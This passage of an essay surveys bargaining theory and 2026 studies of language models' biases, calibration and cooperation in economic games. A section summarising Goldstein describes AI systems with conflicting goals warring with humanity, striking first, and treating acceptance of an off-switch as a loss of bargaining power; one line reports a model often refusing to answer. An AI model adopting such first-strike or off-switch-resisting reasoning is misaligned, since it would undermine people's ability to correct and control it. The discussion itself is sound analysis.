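An AI system might also learn people's errors as if they were values. Suppose a system infers what a diplomat wants from the proposals the diplomat rejects. If reactive devaluation makes the diplomat reject a fair plan because a rival proposed it, the system may conclude that the diplomat dislikes the plan's terms or wants the rival to lose. It could then act on that conclusion without any bias in its own reasoning. The diplomat might have dropped the objection after thinking it over, but the system would have no reason to. Clifton suggests that inferring preferences is especially hard in such cases, because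 people's choices also depend on what they believe about the other side. Greater rationality may therefore not cure inherited biases, since the error may be in the system's goals.

### Inspection, disclosure and merger

Optimists reply that AI agents may have ways to build trust that people lack. People can't show one another their intentions, but an AI agent could let others examine its program. Clifton describes agents that make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect one another. In the secret weapons case, the copies could compare the two weapons and report only that A's chance of winning was 0.5. Both sides would learn what they needed for a deal without revealing how their weapons worked.

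Agents sometimes reveal private information simply because they can prove it. Suppose strength runs from 1 to 10, and any side can prove its strength with no downside. A side with a strength of 10 will do so. Others can then infer that a silent side has a strength of at most 9, so a side with 9 gains by proving it, and so on until only the weakest has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail when the proof would also expose a weakness, so Clifton considers disclosure that depends on a promise not to exploit what it reveals.

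Two AI systems might also replace themselves with a shared successor. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this possibility in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), which compares AI systems with two corporations that want to work together. If the corporations trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with each other's secrets. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged firm has to keep its managers and staff working for its interests. Dai suggests that merging could be much more attractive to AI systems, which could create a third AI to serve the aims of both. They might build it in a place that both could watch and transfer their resources to it gradually, so that neither could gain much by cheating partway through. In the two-year example, a successor that controlled A's forces and aimed to carry out the treaty would give B the 40 it was due, so B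 would have no reason to attack.

If agents could do all this reliably, they would remove two of the main causes of rational conflict. Clifton gives three reasons why they might not. Early in the development of AGI, rivals may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors or understand one another's inner workings. A system that stopped to make itself more transparent might also fall dangerously behind a rival that didn't. And some facts may always be too complicated to disclose. For example, there may be no short proof of how hard a large AI civilisation would fight, if the only way to find out is to simulate it in many imagined situations.

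Commitment would still not resolve clashing demands, because agents may have to commit before they know what others have done. Better commitment could even make conflict worse, since agents may make more threats when their threats are more credible. Clifton's remedies include commitments with a fallback, such as a promise to use a second bargaining procedure if the two demands are incompatible. Another proposal, called a surrogate goal, would give an AI system an extra aversion to something harmless, so that an extortionist could threaten that instead of something its owner values. Carrying out the threat would then do little real harm.

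A program that can copy itself to other computers may be much harder to hold to an agreement than a person. People have bodies and addresses, so others can usually find and punish them if they break an agreement.

### If the two sides were AI and humanity

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power roughly equals ours. He argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between such parties. The two sides would never have fought each other before, and nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of victory. AI systems and people might also analyse the same evidence differently. Some people might give themselves a 100 per cent chance of winning because they can't imagine AI as anything but an obedient servant. This last cause is an ordinary human bias, so better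 judgement could fix that part of the problem.

Goldstein also worries about shifts in power. If AI systems keep improving, humanity is in B's position in the two-year example and has a reason to act while it is still strong. The AI systems could foresee this and strike first. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational parties can often bargain their way through gradual shifts, so sudden jumps in ability would be the most dangerous. Some possible compromises would themselves shift power, since an AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who allowed an AI system to improve itself.

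His third concern is how far a war would go once it had started. He uses a game in which each side chooses between total and limited war, with the first side's payoff listed first:

| | Second side: total war | Second side: limited war |
|---|---|---|
| First side: total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| First side: limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but with these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. In human wars, borders, coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians help each side guess where the other will stop. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, called these focal points. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, which would leave them with fewer focal points.

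Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities more carefully, capping their growth, and giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions. His argument is most persuasive as a list of conditions that would make peace harder. It does not establish how likely war is, and simulated crises between language models can provide only indirect evidence. His model also treats each side as a single actor, but AI systems that work for rival companies and governments might never form one side. Goldstein replies that a war would not require an AI government, since loosely coordinated systems could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign.

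### When irrationality helps

Some human departures from self-interest make cooperation easier, so an agent without them might cooperate less. In the trust game, one player has $10 and can give it to a second player. The money doubles if it is handed over, and the second player decides how much of the $20 to send back. A purely selfish second player would keep it all, so the first player, foreseeing this, keeps the $10 and the second gets nothing. But if guilt would stop the second player from returning less than $13, the first can safely hand over the money and gain $3, while the second gains $7.

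The economist Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on cases like this. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush may expose a lie, yet a person can benefit greatly from being known to blush, because others will trust them with opportunities they would deny to a skilled liar. In *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, a summary of Frank's 1988 book, Collins (2012) describes a similar use for anger. Anger makes people punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off, so it deters cheating, as the desire for revenge does in Omohundro's example.

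Frank took inspiration from Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an inability to act rationally can be an advantage in bargaining. For example, a threat is useless against someone who plainly can't understand it.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, defend Frank's theory but warn that commitment can also hurt the common good. They discuss the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. If everyone knows that a player angrily refuses anything below 40 out of 100, that player will tend to receive offers of at least 40. The anger gets that player a larger share but doesn't increase the total. If two people each feel entitled to 60, their commitments clash, as in Clifton's account, and both lose.

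*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory relies on constrained maximisation, the idea that rational people can adopt a lasting disposition to cooperate with others who share it. Critics have attacked this idea severely, because a self-interested person still does better by cheating once the other player has cooperated. Emotions help only if they prevent this cheating and others can tell real guilt from an imitation.

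An AI agent would not need guilt or anger if it could commit itself in another way, such as by showing its code. Losing these emotions would matter most for an agent that did not yet have such a substitute. A model trained on human text may have learned to act as a guilty or angry person would, but others could rely on this only if it still acted that way when the stakes were high.

### Whether first impulses are generous

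A related claim is that people are more generous when they don't stop to think. In 2012 the psychologist David Rand and two colleagues argued that everyday life rewards cooperation, so people make a habit of it and keep cooperating in situations where selfishness would earn them more. Some of them notice this when they have time to reflect. If Rand and his colleagues are right, long deliberation could make an agent less cooperative while reducing its mistakes about its own interests.

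One of the 2012 experiments used a public goods game in which four players had $4 each and the organisers doubled the pot. Some players had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Among those who obeyed the time limits, the fast group gave about 15 percentage points more of their money than the slow group.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. The fast and slow groups differed by about 10 points among people who obeyed the time limits, but when everyone was counted, the fast group gave 0.37 points less than the slow group, which is practically no difference.

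The first comparison is misleading because about two-thirds of the people in the fast group missed the deadline, while few in the slow group answered too soon. Earlier studies had found that people who decide quickly tend to give more, so dropping the slow deciders from the fast group would make that group look more generous even if time pressure had no effect. The comparison that includes everyone also has a weakness, because if most people in the fast group ignored the deadline, the experiment was a poor test of real time pressure.

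Later tests had mixed results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* got more people to meet the deadline and found that time pressure increased cooperation. It reported that this was the first such result from a group unconnected to the original team, after 12 independent studies of time limits had found no positive effect. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* argued that a 10-second limit is too long, especially when people have already had unlimited time to read the instructions. It applied the time limit to reading the instructions instead, and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell.

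Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, returned to the hypothesis with a pooled analysis of 91 experiments. Other researchers who pooled the literature found a smaller positive effect of intuition on cooperation than earlier reviews had, and they could detect no effect once they excluded six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion rather than reason. That encouragement may do more than speed up decisions, since it could also suggest that the experimenter hopes for generosity. This evidence is too weak to predict that an AI system will become more selfish by reasoning for longer, but researchers can test this directly by having different models play the same games.

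## Whether greater capability and reasoning training remove the biases

If optimisation removes errors that hurt performance, newer and more capable models should show fewer human biases than older ones. But if models mainly copy people, larger models should copy them better. Tests published in 2026 partly support both predictions. Greater capability and reasoning training have removed many errors on problems where a model can calculate the answer, but they have helped much less with judgements that have no formula. Models are also still often far too confident in their answers.

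### Better beliefs, more human preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 16 classic questions from psychology. Ten concerned beliefs, such as whether a small sample is as reliable as a large one, and six concerned preferences, such as how heavily to weigh a loss. The researchers took a leading large model, a smaller model and an older one from each company, and asked each question 100 times. They called an answer human-like if it was the mistake most people make. The table counts the questions on which a clear majority of a large model's answers were rational or human-like.

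| Large model | Rational on beliefs (of 10) | Human-like on preferences (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Newer models got more of the belief questions right, but they also gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two belief questions right, and the smaller, newer Gemini 1.5 Flash got five. Anthropic's older Claude 2 gave the human-like answer to one preference question, and the smaller, newer Claude 3 Haiku did so on three.

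In one preference question, the chooser has just received $1,000 and can take another $500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In its companion, they have received $2,000 and must either lose $500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both cases, the certain option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain gain but gamble on the loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B never did. An agent that cared only about the average payoff would be indifferent between the options, so a single switch would not prove an error, but indifference does not explain switching in the same direction in every run.

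Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make large models share people's preferences, while more data and computing power may help them reach statistically correct answers, but they tested neither idea. Another possibility is that a belief question has a right answer that training can reward, whereas a preference is wrong only if it conflicts with another preference, and a rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice the conflict.

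Some of the right answers may also have come from memory, because the questions are famous. Memory is less of a concern in a forecasting task that used freshly generated numbers. The models saw a chart of 40 values from a random series and predicted what came next. People usually expect an unusually high or low value to persist for longer than it will. The smaller models made this error too. The larger ones were close to correct about the next value but made the error when predicting five steps ahead. All 12 models came out between 2022 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model, so this study can't show what reasoning training does.

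### Reasoning models and three pairs of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning and conversational models directly. They gave 20 models and 360 Americans three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Average | Option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
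| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses in place of gains. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. They either stated the odds or showed 20 or 100 past payoffs from which the model had to infer the odds. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times.

Ge and colleagues measured how often each model picked a given option in each version of a question, then correlated these rates with the choices of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of choices rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all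 scored below 0.5, and people scored 0.14.

None of the seven leading models made choices that correlated above 0.42 with human choices. The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. Describing the same amounts as gains or losses swayed the conversational models considerably more than it swayed people. These results fit the view that machines have their own biases better than the view that they inherit human ones.

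All the leading models behaved less like the ideal agent when they had to infer the odds from past payoffs instead of being told them. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones, while people behaved more like the ideal agent. A real negotiator or planner usually has a record of past results and no stated odds, so tests with stated odds may overstate how well the models would do in practice.

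Two models from the same company can differ in many ways besides their training in reasoning. The researchers therefore also used open models that come in pairs. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, has a conversational version and a mathematical version, each with 7 billion parameters. They used similar pairs for Qwen 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. In each pair, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was much closer to the ideal agent.

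The Olmo 3 models could also be tested partway through post-training. The two versions already differed after the stage in which a model imitates written examples, and later training on preferences and checkable tasks had no systematic effect. This suggests that imitating worked solutions may be enough to produce the difference, without any reward for correct results. However, these comparisons don't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a new habit of writing out the calculation.

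Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for a general claim about rationality. The researchers chose pairs on which people tend to depart from the theory, which probably explains the very low human score. Their ideal agent is also stricter than expected utility theory, which allows a cautious person to take a guaranteed 3,500 over an 80 per cent chance of 5,000. Changing one's answer when the options swap places is an error by either standard, so the results on option order are more convincing evidence that reasoning models are more rational.

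### Models released since mid-2026

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found the same trend in newer models. Each model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. A model that maximises its average payoff should switch to the sure payment between 9 and 10 tokens, which gives a score of roughly 9.5. With extended reasoning switched off, GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

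The researchers then reworded the question in 68 ways and changed how they presented the options. The answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure payments together or one at a time. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to answer. Greater capability therefore doesn't make every developer's models behave the same way.

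Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models are steady because they calculate, and a calculation gives the same result however someone words the question. Results from the older models support this explanation, since those models came closer to the average payoff when they saw all the options at once or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make calculation easier.

A model that calculates in a small token game may behave differently when more is at stake. In gambles for dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8 per cent of the average to avoid the risk. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 15 per cent, so they would accept $8.5 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. This caution need not be a bias, because a second $5 million may be worth less than the first.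 But people also become more cautious as stakes rise, and the models may have copied them.

Recent models show little sign of strong loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports loss-aversion coefficients between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, where 1 is neutral. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took a gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average than a sure payment, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was worth less. When the two were worth the same, they usually took the sure payment.

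Recent models also do well on beliefs. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new problems and gave them to models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one type of problem, 1 per cent of cases have some condition, and a test detects 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged case has the condition is

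(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083

or about 8 per cent. People often neglect how rare the condition is and give a much higher figure. The newest models were close to the right answer whether the condition affected 1, 10 or 30 per cent of cases.

Jhang also tested for hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was always likely. When the newest models were told an outcome and asked to predict it as if they didn't know, they gave it a lower probability on average than they had before learning it, which is the opposite of the human error. Calling one of two options the current arrangement had no confirmed effect on the models' choices when the label was random, but advice from someone who had studied the case had a large effect. Small models can still do badly. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B gave estimates that followed a randomly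 generated number almost completely, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates barely moved.

### Judgements without a formula

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the main evidence against a benefit from reasoning. Kraishan gave seven models 30 management scenarios from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had two versions, one with the misleading feature and one without. The score was the average shift in answers between the two versions, as a share of the answer scale. A score of 0 meant no bias, and a positive score meant a shift in the same direction as the human bias.

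The reasoning models were no less biased than their conversational counterparts. Their scores averaged 0.031 higher when direction was ignored, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thinking for longer did not reliably reduce the bias in any model. Anchoring was the only bias that was clearly in the same direction as in humans, with a score of 0.163. Describing the same facts as gains or losses had the opposite effect to the one seen in humans, with a score of −0.336. Loss aversion also appeared to be reversed, but five scenarios were too few to establish this.

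GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were tested both in this study and in the one by Ge and colleagues, where they came close to the ideal agent, so the difference in tasks probably explains the different results. A model can calculate the value of a gamble by multiplication, but there is no formula for how large a budget a manager should set after seeing an irrelevant number. A model that thinks for longer therefore has nothing definite to check its answer against. This matters for negotiation, where an opening offer can act as an anchor. Among the earlier studies that Jhang reviews, one found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, while another found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

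However, the models in Kraishan's test did little reasoning. GPT-5.1 used an average of fewer than 120 tokens (fragments of text) per question, whatever limit the researcher set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. The results do not show what several pages of reasoning would do. Some of the reversed scores may also come from models calculating average payoffs, as Kraishan suggests for loss aversion, so a score far from 0 is not always a sign of poor judgement.

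Reasoning also failed to help in software engineering. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that models became more sensitive to misleading features when they had to reason step by step. The most biased model was a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained to reason. That model dates from early 2025, but the comparison is useful because the original Llama also became more biased when prompted to reason.

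### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Consistency is harder when related questions arrive separately. For example, an 80 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $24 are both worth $4.80 on average. In experiments from the 1970s, people offered such pairs often chose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

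An agent that prefers one gamble but puts a higher price on another can be vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it prefers the safer gamble but values it at $4.50 and the riskier one at $5.50. If it starts with the riskier gamble, it will swap it for the safer one, sell that for $4.60 and buy back the riskier one for $5.40. It then holds what it started with and has lost 80 cents.

In 2026 a single author tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash for preference reversals and described the results on an online forum. For each of 28 pairs of gambles, the author asked a model which gamble it preferred and, in separate requests, what price it would put on each. The experiment took 25,920 requests, and the model answered each one with no memory of its other answers.

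The measure is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices favour different gambles. If c is the share of choices that favour the safer gamble and v is the share of price comparisons that do, with ties split evenly, then

inconsistency = c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

For example, if a model chooses the safer gamble 80 per cent of the time but prices it higher 35 per cent of the time, its inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Average inconsistency was 48.4 per cent at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest. Inconsistency fell in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5.

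At the highest settings, 25.4 of the remaining 30.7 points of inconsistency followed the human pattern of choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher. A model that answered at random would score 50 per cent, so the author also calculated the least disagreement that the answers could contain, which is the gap between c and v. This minimum fell only from 34.2 to 27.1 per cent, so reasoning removed more of the random disagreement than of the systematic kind.

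Some of the systematic part may not be an error. Several pairs had nearly equal average payoffs, and the author counted prices within 25 cents of each other as a tie. If a model priced both gambles correctly and always took the safer one, v would be 0.5 and c would be 1. It would score 50 per cent on that pair, with a 50-point gap between c and v, without making a mistake. Recent models tend to take the safer option when the averages are equal, so the fall between settings is better evidence than the level. Other researchers have yet to repeat the test.

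### Knowing when they don't know

Overconfidence can prevent a deal when both sides expect to win. One sign of overconfidence in a model is guessing, and leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. According to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Yet on the questions it did not answer correctly, it guessed 59 per cent of the time instead of declining. In the firm's October tests, the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 per cent.

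Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. At the higher rate, a model would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions, while at the lower rate it would give about 2 and decline 38. This wide range among leading models suggests that capability alone doesn't stop a model from guessing. Guessing isn't quite the same as overconfidence, though, because a student who loses nothing for a wrong answer should guess even when unsure, and a model may have learned to do the same from tests that do not penalise errors.

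Asking models how sure they are is a more direct test of overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on research questions but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence nearly matched its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find, but it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

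ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions by squaring the gap between stated confidence and the result. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who picks at random among four options and honestly says 25 per cent scores 0.1875 on average. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with a minute per question.

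Reasoning helped here up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort (lower is better). Larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

The gap between a model's confidence and its success can be much larger on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62 per cent, but it settled only nine, or 10 per cent. It often treated a promising partial argument as a full proof. Its estimates were still informative, since it settled three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80 to 89 per cent but only two of the 42 it rated at 50 to 59 per cent.

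In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed which of several answers a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether the guess was right. The paper also cites research finding that imitating examples tends to leave a model's confidence accurate, while training for reward makes it overconfident. If so, the training that makes models better at solving problems could also make them worse at judging their own chances of success. None of these tests asked a model to predict whether it would win a dispute, so they provide only indirect evidence about bargaining.

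### Telling a model to be rational

Simply telling a model to be rational has little effect. When Bini and colleagues told their models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 on questions about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce the biases on three questions about risk. Adding a summary of common human errors and telling the models to avoid them lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points.

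Models may treat a description of an error as an example to follow. Yechiam and Tarabeih saw something similar when models copied loss aversion from papers about it. Instructions to question a mental shortcut also failed in *CogBias* (2026), lowering accuracy by 4.4 per cent on tests of judgement and making little difference on tests of how models process information. The study of software engineering found no significant improvement from common prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.

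Asking for several estimates, which can improve people's judgements, is no more dependable. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on problems about rare conditions rose by about 1 percentage point. Kraishan had slightly more success by telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but the average drop, from about 0.16, was only 0.015 and was not statistically significant.

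## Whether models that reason better cooperate better

Reasoning training makes models better at working out which of two gambles pays more. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the same skill favours defection, so a model that calculates well might cooperate less than one that answers immediately. Two studies from 2025 found this pattern in early reasoning models, but later tests with more models found a much weaker one.

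### Two studies in which reasoning reduced cooperation

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o in a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally. A player who gives gets only 50 points back, but the other three get 50 each. GPT-4o gave in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, and in about a third of trials when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by about 58 per cent.

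The extra steps may have changed the model's aim as well as its reasoning. The prompt did not say whether the model should care about the other players, and GPT-4o devised the steps itself. In one trial, the steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such an instruction will keep its points even if its reasoning has not improved.

Li and Shirado then compared four conversational models with their reasoning counterparts in six games, three about giving and three about punishment. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in two of the games, both single-round.

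| Conversational model / reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

In the third giving game, where the model could share 100 points with a partner who had none, every reasoning version gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart. But Claude's cooperation hardly changed with reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training, almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Results on punishment were mixed. In one game, a player could spend 6 points to take 30 from someone who had taken points from a third person. GPT-4o did this in 98 trials and o1 in 59, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than the non-reasoning versions.

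Groups of four models also played a public goods game for ten rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o then gave less as the rounds went on, while o1 gave somewhat more, and groups with two of each ended up cooperating less than half the time. The study's title refers to David Rand's theory that people's first impulses are generous, but the evidence for this in humans is weak.

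Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every agent joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could reward and punish one another, or a group without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's pot. The researchers multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Agents in the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The table compares the models with people in the 2006 experiment that the researchers based the game on.

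| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

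All five reasoning entries rank below all four conversational models. But across its three settings, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. This trend is only suggestive, because the high setting was run only once, as was o1-preview. Despite contributing more, the high-effort agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, probably because punishment destroyed so many tokens. The conversational models mostly used rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

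### Twenty-five models and thirty-eight games

A much larger comparison gives little support to a general link between reasoning and selfishness. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 51,906 trials of 38 games with 25 models from seven developers. The models scored similarly on competition and coordination, with a standard deviation for coordination of 6 per cent of the mean. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Each rate is averaged over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played once, but this is only loosely comparable with the models' rates, because the models usually played ten rounds and so had more reason to cooperate.

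The study includes three direct comparisons between models with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.0 per cent for its conversational model V3. In all three pairs, reasoning improved scores in games that test how many steps ahead a player thinks, but it did not consistently raise or lower cooperation.

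Affonso reports that a model's developer predicted how much it cooperated better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. Affonso suggests that models learn similar logic and mathematics from similar pretraining text, but that developers' post-training differs in what it teaches them about how to treat others. The models' written explanations fit this account, with Claude Opus 4.6 mentioning fairness 4.7 times per 1,000 words and GPT-5 Nano 0.2 times. Because the study compared finished models, it could not test which part of the training made the difference.

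Outside Anthropic, the developer's name is also a weaker guide to how often a model cooperates. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8. Part of this spread comes from changes between generations, which went in opposite directions at the two companies. Cooperation in OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 in Gemini 3. Neither trend held across the company's whole range, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7. Most of these models now have successors, and because rates change so much between versions, these results are a poor guide to how the successors will behave.

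The choice of opponents also affects the rankings. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials of each pairing. The nine leading models played only scripted opponents, once each. This affects the scores of models that reciprocate, because they cooperate more when their opponents do. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 68.5 and 5.1 per cent. But Opus's opponents cooperated about 72 per cent of the time, and Haiku's only about half. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, nearly half of the gap between the two models would disappear. This estimate is rough because some opponents defected only in response to Haiku's own defections. More cooperative opponents would do little to raise the cooperation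 rate of GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated just 2.1 per cent of the time even after an opponent had cooperated.

A single game can't establish how cooperative a model is in general, because so much depends on the set-up. Llama 3.3 70B contributed over 90 per cent of its tokens in the game with sanctions, but Affonso found that it cooperated only 20 per cent of the time, and more often after a defection than after cooperation. When it played a prisoner's dilemma without reasoning in *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated every time. The amount of visible history can also matter. In the same paper, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when shown one past round, but 25 per cent when shown 80. Llama and two other models kept cooperating however much history they were shown.

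### The last round

Cooperation in the last round is harder to explain as self-interest, because the other player can no longer retaliate. People cooperate about 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, about the same as in the round before. At least some of its last-round defections were retaliation against scripted opponents that had defected. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth.

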